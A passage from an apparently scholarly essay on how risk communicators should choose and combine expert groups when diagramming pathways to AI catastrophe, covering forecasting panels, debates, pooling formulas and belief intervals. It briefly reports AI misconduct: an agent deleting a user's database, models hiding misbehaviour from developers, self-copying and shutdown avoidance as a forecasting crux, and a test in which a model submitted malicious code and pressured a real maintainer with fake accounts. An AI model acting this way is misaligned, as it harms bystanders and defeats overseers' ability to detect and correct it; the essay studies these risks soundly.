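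An expert model built from this panel would give cyberattacks, weapons and concentrated power at least as much space as an AI with the wrong goals. Similarly, LEAP's forecasters most often expected the smaller harm event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Military systems were the next most common answer.

The wording of the questions explains part of this shift. They covered only five years and set a low threshold, which favours familiar dangers such as cybercrime over a takeover by machines that may not exist yet. But the safety specialists at the 2026 Summit also wanted more work on people using AI to seize power, and machine-learning researchers were worried about engineered viruses and authoritarian rulers. Groups that organisers recruited in very different ways therefore support pathways through misuse and concentrated power, which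 is a good reason to include them whichever group supplies the rest of the diagram.

The catalogue's labels also make the ranking a poor guide to structure. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from misuse, accidents and misaligned AI, so a panellist could have expressed a fear of rogue systems under more than one heading. Some entries can also cause others. Competition could lead a company to release a system with dangerous capabilities, which criminals could then use for a cyberattack. In an influence diagram these would be three nodes on one path, and asking which was the greatest risk would make little sense.

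Concentrated power could satisfy the Delphi study's definition of catastrophe without killing anyone, for example through permanent authoritarian rule. If the diagram ends in mass death, the communicator must ask the panel how concentrated power would lead to it. If the panellists had a different outcome in mind, the diagram needs another final node.

The safeguards column is more useful for a diagram about public policy. The estimate for competition fell by more than half, while the estimate for concentrated power fell by less than two-fifths. One panellist explained that the organisations developing AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits, so their advantage reinforces itself. The comparison is only suggestive, because different people rated the two risks and may have imagined different safeguards.

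### Averages that hide opposed camps

Each of the 272 experts could name up to three of the 24 risks as their main concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, but only 26.8% of the experts named it. Concentrated power followed with 23.5%, and large-scale disinformation with 22.1%. A diagram showing only the most common choice would leave out the choices of most of the panel.

Probabilities can hide more disagreement than rankings do. If everyone on one panel of 100 people puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, while on another panel 80 people say 1% and 20 say 46%, both panels have a mean of 10%, though nobody on the second believes anything close to that. The second panel's median is 1%, which matches the majority's view but doesn't reflect the minority's. Since the Delphi study reports means and LEAP mostly reports medians, their figures could differ even if the same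 people had answered the same question.

A median can also depend heavily on a few invitations. If 55 of 100 panellists say 1% and 45 say 25%, the median is 1%. Adding 11 more people who say 25% would raise the median to 25%, without anyone changing their mind.

Real panels contain wide disagreements. When LEAP asked what share of revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered with AI, the median expert said 25%. A quarter of the experts said more than half, and another quarter said less than 10%. A wide spread does not prove the panel has separate camps, since opinions may vary smoothly between the extremes. FRI has said it plans to look for groups of panellists who answer many questions alike, which could reveal camps that cut across the professions.

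Such disagreements remained in the Delphi study after discussion between rounds. Saeri and colleagues found that experts differed most over the probability of catastrophic outcomes, especially for misaligned AI, dangerous capabilities and concentrated power. Some panellists doubted that AI systems have goals of their own, and said the harm comes from human values built into the model. Another replied that a coding agent that deletes a company's database while completing a task is already pursuing a goal that conflicts with its user's. The mean of about 17% for misaligned AI combines their answers, but a communicator can't use it to decide whether to draw the arrow from an AI system's goals to the harm.

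## Testing one group's claim to be preferred over another's

Communicators who must choose a source group usually cannot settle the dispute on its merits, which is why they need the group. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can reasonably trust one supposed expert over another without becoming an expert. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, signs of interest or bias, and track records.

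Goldman also distinguishes a strong sense of "expert" from a weak one. An expert in the strong sense holds many true beliefs about the main questions of a subject and can use them to answer new ones. An expert in the weak sense knows the evidence and how leading researchers interpret it. An interviewer can test whether someone is an expert on AI catastrophe in the weak sense by asking them to explain the main arguments and the replies to them. Nobody can yet test whether someone is an expert in the strong sense, because that would require knowing who is right.

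### Credentials and interests

Goldman treats a credential as a form of agreement, because the people who award a doctorate certify that a student has mastered the methods and facts they consider basic. Credentials therefore work only where a field agrees on the basics. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* quotes Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who concluded that no field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on risks from advanced AI. He knew of nobody who had clearly put more thought into those risks than Nick Bostrom or staff at MIRI, but thinking hard about a question does not guarantee a good answer.

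All four groups now have some kind of credential, but each credential certifies something narrower than judgement about catastrophe. Publishing at a leading conference shows that someone can do machine-learning research. The title of superforecaster is unusual because it certifies accurate forecasting, but mostly on subjects such as elections and gold prices.

Credentials can still show that a warning deserves a hearing. *Big bang, low bar* responds to an editorial in the journal *Nature* that dismissed such concerns as fearmongering. It argues that scientists of Stuart Russell's standing had raised them, that *Nature* had assembled no comparable expertise on the other side, and that the bar for taking a possible catastrophe seriously should be low. That is a good reason to include a pathway in the diagram, but it doesn't help much in estimating how probable the pathway is.

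To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a comparison of published research on new cancer drugs. Studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for studies sponsored by drug companies. Goldman thinks that if a novice has good evidence of bias in only one of two experts, and no other basis for choosing between them, the novice should trust the other.

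If groups are judged by their conflicts of interest, superforecasters do best, since few of them have careers that depend on AI. Safety specialists find it easier to raise money when people believe in the danger, machine-learning researchers benefit when AI development continues, and company staff have interests that could bias them in either direction. Policy specialists may gain work from new rules. But a passer-by with no stake in AI would do just as well as the superforecasters, so this test can only lower trust in a group that has some other claim to knowledge.

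### When agreement adds nothing

Siding with the larger number of experts can mislead a novice when some of them are as likely to agree with a false claim as with a true one. Goldman shows this using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Suppose a specialist is twice as likely to say that an arrow belongs in the diagram when it does as when it doesn't. Hearing the specialist say so doubles the odds that it belongs. A colleague then examines the reasoning, and would agree 80% of the time if the specialist is right but only 40% of the time if the specialist is wrong. The colleague's agreement doubles the odds again. Followers who would agree 80% of the time in both cases leave the odds unchanged, however many of them there are.

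The machine-learning researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey probably gave the most independent answers, since safety specialists often rely on the same few writers and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament shared information in teams. But many of the researchers had hardly thought about the question, and independent answers help little if each contains little information. A small group can outweigh a large one if its members are more reliable and more independent. To apply this, a communicator would need to know how reliable each group is, which the comparison was supposed to show.

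### Track records and regular environments

Goldman thinks past success may be a novice's best evidence of whom to trust. In 2000, only someone with special knowledge could say whether people in Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to check by looking up. Forecasts of next year's AI systems become checkable in the same way. Such checks on forecasts from the 2022 tournament showed that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. A forecast of extinction by 2100 can't be checked yet, so it can't help anyone choose a source group today.

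Goldman allows trust to extend somewhat beyond the questions already checked, since people who have proved their skill can train others and vouch for them. But *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives a reason to doubt that accuracy about next year's models justifies trust in a forecast about 2100. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent a career studying how intuition goes wrong, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein had studied fire commanders and others whose intuitions were impressively good. They agreed that people develop skilled intuition only in an environment with regular, recognisable cues, where they get enough practice and quick, clear feedback.

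Nurses caring for newborn babies meet these conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before blood tests did, although at first they couldn't explain how. Stock pickers do not meet the conditions, and Kahneman and Klein thought the same of long-range political forecasters. They called long-range political forecasting impossible, which now looks too strong, because Tetlock and colleagues later found that specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons up to 25 years ahead.

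Kahneman and Klein add that most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks but not others. Weather forecasters are better at predicting rain than hail, and auditors may be good at checking accounts but poor at spotting fraud. Professionals often can't tell where their skill ends, so their confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. The table applies the two conditions to parts of an AI catastrophe.

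| Part of the chain | Regular enough to learn? | Feedback | Who gets practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A present-day model exploits a badly written reward | Largely | Days or weeks, over many tests | Safety specialists and machine-learning researchers |
| AI reaches a stated ability within two years | Partly | Months | Researchers and forecasters |
| A government restricts an AI product after an accident | Partly, judging by other industries | Years, with few cases | Policy specialists |
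| A system far more capable than people pursues a goal its developers did not intend | Unknown | None so far | Nobody |
| An AI system overpowers humanity | Unknown | None in time to be useful | Nobody |

Even quick feedback can mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing hands between patients, and so spread the disease. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by penalising a model whenever it visibly misbehaves. If the model learns to hide its misbehaviour, the developer will see what looks like steady improvement and become wrongly confident.

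These conditions apply to intuition, not to explicit reasoning. An engineer can calculate whether a new bridge will stand without having seen similar bridges fall. A safety specialist could likewise be right about unprecedented systems because of a sound argument, but that argument then has to persuade people who do not share the specialist's intuitions.

### Whether debate reveals the better judges

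A novice who cannot follow every technical claim can still watch how two experts respond to each other. If one answers every objection and the other has no reply, Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the first knows more, though a fluent debater can create the same impression without the knowledge.

FRI gave debate a good chance to work in April and May 2023 by running an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents learn to state each other's views fairly and look together for evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project in detail, and a version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

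The organisers recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) and 11 people who were concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of the concerned participants. Others came from a wider search for safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. Several of the concerned participants also had strong forecasting records, so the project was not simply a comparison of proven forecasters with specialists.

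For eight weeks the participants argued on an online forum and held one-to-one video calls, most of which had a moderator. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. The sceptics also had extra reading and were offered question sessions with specialists. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a permanent takeover that left most people alive and the economy intact would not count.

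| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year by which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
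| At least one of a wider set of bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The two medians each moved toward the other by a fifth of their starting value, which reduced the concerned group's estimate from 250 times the sceptics' to about 170 times. Much of this small movement had little to do with the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one credited something like an argument, which was a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arrived.

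Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the deadlock. In a survey at the end, each side described the other's best arguments much as the other side did. The concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard and distrusted long chains of theory. The sceptics knew that the concerned group saw alignment as an unsolved technical problem and expected commercial pressure to make developers careless. Still, some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them, and people can summarise an argument without fully understanding it.

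A novice watching this debate would have found no clear winner. That makes Goldman's test hard to use here, because most debates on AI risk give people far less time and help than this one did. The result does not show that the sides were equally well informed, however, and 22 people whom the organisers chose for their strong disagreement can't represent whole professions.

### What would change their minds

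The organisers also asked participants for cruxes, events that would shift their estimates if they happened, usually by 2030. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. They ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much someone can expect to learn from the answer.

Suppose a concerned participant puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 25%, and thinks there is a 20% chance that some reassuring event will happen by 2030. If it happens, the estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. Weighting these by their chances gives 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7%, which is 25% again. The average has to match the current estimate, because someone who expected their estimate to rise on average should already have raised it.

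The value comes from reducing uncertainty, which statisticians measure by entropy. The entropy of a probability *p* is −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. With logarithms to base 2, the entropy of a 25% estimate is 0.811. The weighted average of the entropies at 6.2% and 29.7% is 0.769, about 5% lower. Learning whether the event happened is therefore worth about 5% as much as learning for certain whether AI will cause the catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues give this example because it has about the same value as the best question they found for a typical concerned participant. The best question for a typical sceptic was worth almost 10%.

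The best crux the two groups shared was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. In a typical pairing of a sceptic with a concerned participant, the answer should reduce the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or about 5%. Such a finding would raise the sceptics' median forecast from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only a 1% chance. Several other popular topics had no informational value for the median member of either group, including whether the American economy would grow by more than 4% a year and whether the government would require tests before AI systems are deployed.

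A very low estimate limits how much its holder can expect new evidence to change it. A sceptic at 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance that their estimate will later rise to 1% or above, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already contributes the full 0.1%. Learning the answers to several questions together might close more of the gap, but the organisers asked about each one separately.

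For each group, the most informative question about events by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates. That would not change the median sceptic's estimate, which would rise to 1% if the typical superforecaster came to put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. The questions explain part of this contrast, because a sceptic already near zero has little room to go lower when alignment researchers become less worried. Still, the answers suggest that asking each group which experts to trust would largely reproduce the original disagreement.

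Participants' answers about cruxes also need careful interpretation before anyone draws them as arrows in a causal diagram. Most participants seem to have considered what an event would reveal about the world as well as what it would cause. A strict new AI law could raise their estimates of the risk by signalling that something alarming had happened, even if the law itself made people safer. A communicator who copied that answer into the diagram would then wrongly show the law as increasing the risk.

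### Slow and fast worlds

Rosenberg and colleagues trace the groups' disagreement to four long-run questions: how soon AI would far surpass people in every relevant domain, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing every human would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond to the danger. A diagram could give each question its own node.

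The two groups approached the four questions with different assumptions about change. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a sudden end to humanity unlikely. The concerned participants started from the precedent of humans, a more intelligent species that drove large mammals to extinction on most continents. They were also more willing to trust an argument with several theoretical steps. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, the sceptics also generally see the world as more resilient. None of these assumptions is technical knowledge about AI.

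The groups' forecasts were much closer when the organisers asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of outcomes. These included extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause at least one of them, and the median concerned participant 40%. Because the question changed both the period and the outcomes, the answers don't show which change mattered more. The longer period was probably important, because the sceptics still gave a 1% chance, and the concerned group 32%, that AI would kill more than 60% of people before 2100. The sceptics also spread their probability fairly evenly over the thousand years, while the concerned group concentrated theirs before 2100.

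The groups may therefore disagree less than their headline figures suggest if the diagram has no date attached, but the difference in timing still matters to a voter deciding about a law this decade. The 30% figure also makes "sceptic" a misleading label, and several of the sceptics said they considered even a 1% risk alarmingly high.

### Which field the question belongs to

One argument for the generalists is that forecasting human extinction from AI partly means forecasting geopolitics. *Extinction of the human species* describes three routes from AI to global catastrophe, and only one, a loss of control over a highly capable system, is mainly about how AI behaves. The second is AI making warfare more destructive or escalation more likely, and the third is AI advancing fields such as biology faster than people can govern them.

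The concerned participants' forecasts support this argument. One of their most informative questions was whether two major powers would declare war on each other by 2030. A war would raise their median estimate from 25% to 40%, and three of them had already lowered their estimates because of political news. People who know a lot about AI were relying on their judgement of international politics, in which they may have had no special training.

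The usual reply is that generalists can't use their main method on AI. They typically start from a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before, and adjust for the details of the case. AI catastrophe has no base rate, so forecasters must choose a comparison. New technologies have never wiped out humanity, but the arrival of humans wiped out many other species. One concerned participant argued that when comparisons differ this much, nobody should start with an extremely confident estimate. That is a fair objection to a probability of 0.0001%, the lowest final answer among the sceptics.

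The reply works less well as an argument for using the specialists' number, because specialists also lack base rates to check their theories against. Generalists also keep their advantage on parts of the chain that have precedents, such as whether rival states honour agreements or how governments react to a deadly accident. Neither argument justifies treating one group as the authority on the whole chain, but together they are a good reason for a communicator to ask different groups about different links.

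### Which tests separate the groups

The tests are better at showing which group to prefer on a particular link than which to prefer overall. Safety specialists and machine-learning researchers have a stronger claim on how present-day systems fail, because their practice gives them quick feedback. Policy specialists have a stronger claim on legal responses, and superforecasters perhaps on how states behave in a crisis, because they know the precedents. Track records do not yet favour either superforecasters or experts, but they could as more forecasts about AI can be checked.

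The test of interests favours superforecasters only slightly, because it cannot show that they know enough. Credentials are a reason to hear from all four groups, but neither head counts nor debate has shown that any one group is best at judging the overall probability. Researchers who take their probability of catastrophe from a single group should therefore not justify the choice by claiming that the group has superior expertise. They could give a more modest reason, such as that their readers already see that group's figures in the news and need to understand them.

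## Building the model when the groups disagree

A communicator who can't show that one group is best at judging the whole chain still has to decide what goes in the diagram. The simplest option is to use one group's views and say so. The communicator could also divide the diagram among groups, keep only what they agree on, show their views side by side, or combine their numbers. These options can be mixed, for instance by dividing most of the diagram among several groups and drawing the most disputed part twice.

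Researchers usually hold formal interviews with experts to get numerical estimates, but *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* also recommends them for questions about structure, such as where a system's boundaries lie. No method can supply knowledge that nobody has, though, and *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* warns that some topics have no experts who can make informed predictions. The goals of an AI system far more capable than people may be one of these topics.

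### One named source group

The communicator picks a group, publishes how they recruited its members, and puts the group's name on every copy of the diagram. Anyone can check a diagram titled "How AI safety specialists think AI could cause a catastrophe" by asking AI safety specialists. This works well for a study of how people understand a particular group's claims, such as the warning that AI company staff signed in July 2026. In that study, a misconception is a misunderstanding of the warning, so the study doesn't depend on the signatories being right about AI.

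The usual failure is that summaries stop naming the group of experts. A paper refers to "AI safety specialists" in its methods section but only to "experts" in its abstract, and a newspaper then reports that the public is wrong about AI. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin (2017), in *Informing public perceptions about climate change*, consider it an ethical requirement to include experts with opposing views when a topic is contested and value-laden. A diagram based on one group falls short of that standard if readers take it for expert opinion in general.

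### Different nodes for different groups

The communicator can ask each group about the links it knows best. The chain below shows how this could work for a catastrophe caused by an AI system with the wrong goals. The probabilities are invented.

| Node | Question | Who should supply it | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Will developers build AI that could cause a catastrophe? | Machine-learning researchers and company staff, with superforecasters on timing | 0.7 |
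| Goals | Would such a system pursue a harmful goal its developers did not intend? | Safety specialists and machine-learning researchers, answering separately | 0.2 |
| Deployment | Would someone give it enough access to act on that goal? | Company staff and policy specialists | 0.6 |
| Social response | Would governments and companies fail to stop it in time? | Policy specialists and superforecasters | 0.3 |
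| Lethality | Would it then kill more than a tenth of humanity? | Specialists in pandemics, weapons and infrastructure, with superforecasters | 0.1 |

Multiplying the five probabilities gives about 0.25%. If the diagram ended in loss of control, it would not need the lethality node, and the total would be 2.5%. The chain also needs a second branch for people who use obedient AI to kill or seize power. Safety specialists have less claim to the goals node on that branch, because the goals are human.

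Each probability assumes that the answer to every earlier question was yes. Policy specialists must therefore imagine a dangerous system that already has access to what it needs. If they thought of today's chatbots instead and answered 0.1, the total would fall to 0.08% because of a misunderstanding. Questioning the groups in sequence can help prevent this. In the study *Health Opportunity Costs*, policy experts gave their judgements only after considering what clinical experts had said.

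Groups may also refuse to stay within their own fields. *Opening the research agenda for selection of hot spots for human biomonitoring* describes a Belgian project in which environmental scientists, policy experts and social scientists assessed nine pollution hot spots, each judging only what fell within their field. But natural scientists at the organisers' research centre pushed to assess the public health and research aspects themselves, and after an intense debate they were allowed to.

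The goals node is most likely to cause such a dispute over AI, because whoever supplies its probability largely decides the result. Changing it from 0.2 to 0.01 would cut the total by a factor of twenty. The table therefore gives the node to two groups, and if their answers differ, the communicator should show both. People also need a way to decline a question. In the MIT-led Delphi study, they rated only the risks they said they knew. Experts on flame retardants complained in *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks* that they could report very low confidence but could not say that a question was outside their expertise.

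### Drawing out the nodes by interview

The communicator has to find the nodes before assigning them. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes one method, which the Forecasting Research Institute tried in its AI Conditional Trees project. The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. A conditional tree is a simple network of events in which each link shows how much one event would raise or lower the probability of the next. The final event in this project was human extinction from AI by 2100.

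The interviewer first asked for the person's probability of extinction. The person then thought of possible warning signs by an early date such as 2030, chose one that seemed at least 10% likely, and said how much it would change their estimate. Assuming that sign had appeared, they looked for a stronger one at a later date, and then usually for a third. Staff turned the results into 75 precise forecasting questions. One is whether, by 2050, developers will have to spend more than $5 million trying to disable an AI that has shown power-seeking behaviour such as hacking or manipulating people, a scenario that a lay reader can picture more easily than "misalignment".

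Eight superforecasters rated how much they would learn about extinction from the answers to the questions. On average, the questions due to resolve by 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting sites. Superforecasters mostly valued questions about concrete harms. Experts valued those too, but were more likely than superforecasters to value questions about whether AI systems had the right goals. The samples were small, but the difference is a reason to interview more than one group.

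McCaslin and colleagues did not ask whether the links were causal. Interviewers who borrow the method for an expert model should also ask whether preventing each event would make the catastrophe less likely. If the answer is no, the event does not belong on the causal path.

The interviews were also skewed towards danger. The organisers found experts through their funders and their own contacts, and 13 of the 21 put the chance of extinction above 10%, while only one put it below 1%. Most interviews examined signs of rising risk. A communicator should ask some people, especially sceptics, to start with events that would lower their estimates, because those events are more likely to reveal safeguards.

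### Only the links that every group accepts

Another approach is to list every arrow that any group proposes, ask members of all the groups whether they accept each one, and keep the arrows that enough members of every group accept. The communicator should set the threshold beforehand, say two-thirds of each group. Arrows from competition to careless development, and from AI to more damaging cyberattacks, would probably pass. An arrow from badly specified goals to an AI seeking power might not, because the machine-learning researchers doubt it.

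Including only the arrows that every group accepts suits a short leaflet for people who know nothing about the subject, since few experts would object to its contents. However, it gives every group a veto, so the diagram gets emptier as more groups are consulted. If each of four groups has an independent 80% chance of accepting a correct arrow, that arrow has only a 41% chance of being included. Adding a fifth group lowers the chance to 33%.

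Leaving a disputed arrow out of an influence diagram is also misleading, because a missing arrow means that one factor does not directly affect the other, and some of the experts consulted would deny that. Drawing disputed arrows as dotted lines avoids this without implying that everyone accepts them.

### Parallel models

The communicator can instead draw a separate diagram for each group or school of thought. Granger Morgan, who helped develop the mental-models approach, did something similar in climate science. For *Subjective judgements by climate experts* (1995), Morgan and Keith interviewed 16 leading American climate scientists, asked them for probabilities on quantities such as the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and reported each scientist's answers separately. They found more disagreement on most subjects than scientific consensus documents usually conveyed.

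Both men later contributed to *Methods for Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a report by the US Climate Change Science Program (CCSP) that explains the reasoning. The one expert who disagrees with everyone else may be right, so a panel's views can't be treated like a random sample of measurements scattered around a true value. CCSP therefore advises analysts to follow each expert's view through to the decision and see whether the differences matter, since sometimes they don't.

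Suppose one diagram shows an AI system deceiving its operators, and another shows criminals using a stolen system to design a virus. A proposed law would make AI companies test their systems for hidden goals, which matters mainly in the first diagram, and protect them from theft, which matters mainly in the second. A voter who sees both diagrams can tell which parts of the law depend on which experts are right, which an average of the experts' probabilities would not show.

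Readers may still misinterpret parallel models. Climate researchers often publish scenarios for future emissions without saying how likely each one is. *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2019) reports that users sometimes pick a few of these scenarios or treat them all as equally probable. People shown two diagrams of AI catastrophe might likewise assume both are equally likely, or keep only the one they prefer. Ho and colleagues had experts judge how likely the emissions were, using pairwise comparisons. Doing the same for AI would raise the question of which experts to ask again. At a minimum, the communicator can say how many people in each group endorsed each diagram, and draw separate versions only of the parts that differ.

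### Pooled numbers

Some users, such as a planner comparing AI with pandemics, need a single probability. Pooling the groups' forecasts can provide one, but the result depends heavily on the formula. The superforecasters' 0.38%, the tournament experts' 3% and the Summit attendees' 25% can illustrate this, but they describe different outcomes, so pooling them doesn't produce an estimate of anything.

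| Method | 0.38%, 3% and 25% | Lowest figure cut to 0.0038% | 25% counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9.5% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Median | 3% | 3% | 14% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.3% | 0.7% | 5.7% |

To find the geometric mean of odds, an analyst first divides each probability by the chance that the event does not happen, which gives odds of 0.0038, 0.031 and 0.333. The cube root of their product is 0.034, which converts back to a probability of 3.3%.

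The mean depends mostly on the highest figure, so it hardly moves when the sceptical group's estimate falls a hundredfold, but the geometric mean falls by more than three-quarters. The last column shows what would happen if the organisers split the most worried group in two, perhaps into technical and governance researchers, and both halves said 25%. The split would affect the median most.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), suggests logarithmic pooling for experts who have reached different conclusions from the same evidence. For a yes-or-no event with equally weighted experts, the pooled odds are the geometric mean of the experts' odds. One advantage of this method is that if every expert learns the same new fact and they agree on how strongly it bears on the question, the analyst gets the same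 answer by updating before pooling or after.

The result also depends on whether the analyst pools the links or the totals. In the earlier example, one invented expert gave the three steps of a chain probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and the other gave 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Averaging their totals gives about 12%, but averaging each step and then multiplying gives about 6%. No formula can average an arrow that one group draws and another leaves out, so a pooled figure may not correspond to any diagram that an expert would recognise.

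### Weighting experts by their record

Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a way of pooling estimates that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions from their own field. The organisers know the answers to these questions or soon will. For each quantity, an expert gives a middle estimate, a low figure that they think the true value has a 5% chance of being below, and a high figure that they think it has a 5% chance of being above. Experts score well on accuracy if the true values fall outside these limits about as often as those chances imply. They score well on informativeness if the limits are close together. The product of the two scores determines an expert's weight, and poor performers may get none.

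Performance weighting has a good record. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, analysed 49 studies involving 516 experts, of whom only 133 passed a standard statistical test of accuracy. When they set the weights using about 80% of the test questions and scored the combined judgments on the rest, performance weighting beat equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies.

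To see whether the differences between experts were luck, they also shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel. In 20 of the studies, the real panel's average accuracy was higher than that of at least 95% of the shuffled panels. Luck alone would have produced two or three such studies, so some experts really were better than others.

But Cooke and colleagues tested the weights on held-back questions of the same kind as those used to set them. Many of their studies concerned quantities that nobody could observe soon, such as future sea level, and for these the method assumes that skill on the test questions carries over. That assumption is especially weak for AI catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with long-run estimates of risk, so weighting forecasters by accuracy would give no clear reason to move the pooled estimate up or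 down.

The choice of test questions could also determine whose forecasts receive weight. In the tournament, questions about AI progress would have favoured the experts, while the one about removing carbon dioxide from the air would have favoured the superforecasters. The weights can be unstable even within one field. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, eight of the 20 experts received weight under at least one selection of test questions, and seven of those eight received anywhere from none of the weight to all of it, depending on the selection.

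CCSP notes that Cooke's group has worked mainly on well-defined problems, and that some other decision scientists doubt that experts should be weighted this way. For AI, such weighting is best kept for links with quick feedback, such as how soon systems will reach a stated level of ability.

### Intervals instead of single numbers

Lohn argues that a single probability mixes randomness with ignorance, and illustrates the difference with a die. Someone who has seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank, could reasonably put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3. Only one side definitely has a star, so the evidence supports a star to the degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Two sides definitely lack a star, but the other four could have one, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility represents ignorance, and it would disappear if the person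 could see every side.

For AI, Lohn proposes dividing 100% into certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Belief is the certainty that it will happen, and Plausibility is Belief plus ignorance. To get a probability, Lohn sets ignorance aside and divides Belief by the sum of the two certainties.

By this arithmetic, a large disagreement could conceal some agreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's debate, the sceptics began at about 0.1% and the concerned participants at 25%. The sceptics could have meant 0.05% for catastrophe, 49.95% against and 50% ignorance, while the concerned group meant 0.05% for, 0.15% against and 99.8% ignorance. They would then share a Belief of 0.05% and disagree only about the case against catastrophe and how much they knew. Nobody had asked the participants whether they meant this, but Lohn doubts it because their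 arguments suggest different Beliefs.

An interviewer can ask two more questions, one about the strength of the evidence that a catastrophe will happen and one about the strength of the evidence that it won't. The answers would help to distinguish a machine-learning researcher who says 5% after a minute's thought from a specialist who says 5% after ten years of thought. CCSP advises against most attempts to express uncertainty about a probability, because it holds that there is no true probability to be uncertain about. But it makes an exception for almost exactly this case, in which two experts give the same probability and one knows far more than the other.

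Analysts shouldn't work out the intervals from published probabilities. In another of Lohn's examples, two independent experts are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% are ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%, because each expert adds evidence for catastrophe and neither has any against it. If the remainders are confidence that there will be no catastrophe, a standard formula, Dempster's rule, gives a combined Belief of only 4%. Lohn admits that the various rules can produce strange results, and that experts' answers about evidence may be no more accurate than their probabilities.

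Intervals can also become too wide to use. If each of five links has a probability between 10% and 90%, the product could be anywhere from 0.001% to 59%. In *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change*, Cooke (2014) makes the related objection that people who give up on quantifying uncertainty struggle to carry it through a chain of reasoning. Intervals are therefore most useful for showing which individual links need more research.

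### Links that observation can settle

Before asking any group about a link, the communicator should check whether anyone has observed it. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reported that Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a software project during a July test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, a real person with no part in the test. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

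The communicator no longer needs to poll experts on whether present-day AI agents can take such actions without being told to. The tests don't show how often agents would do so in ordinary use, because the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and given it internet access. Whether a far more capable system would go on to seize power still depends on argument. Splitting a broad node such as "AI pursues harmful goals" into these separate questions lets the communicator draw the observed part as a fact and limit the dispute to the rest. A label on each arrow could then show whether it rests on observation, theoretical argument or a forecast.

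### Whether lay people should help define the model

*Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication* describes the method as a two-way process that involves experts and the public throughout, though it still assumes the expert model is more accurate. The sociologist Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, north-west England, is a well-known challenge to that assumption.

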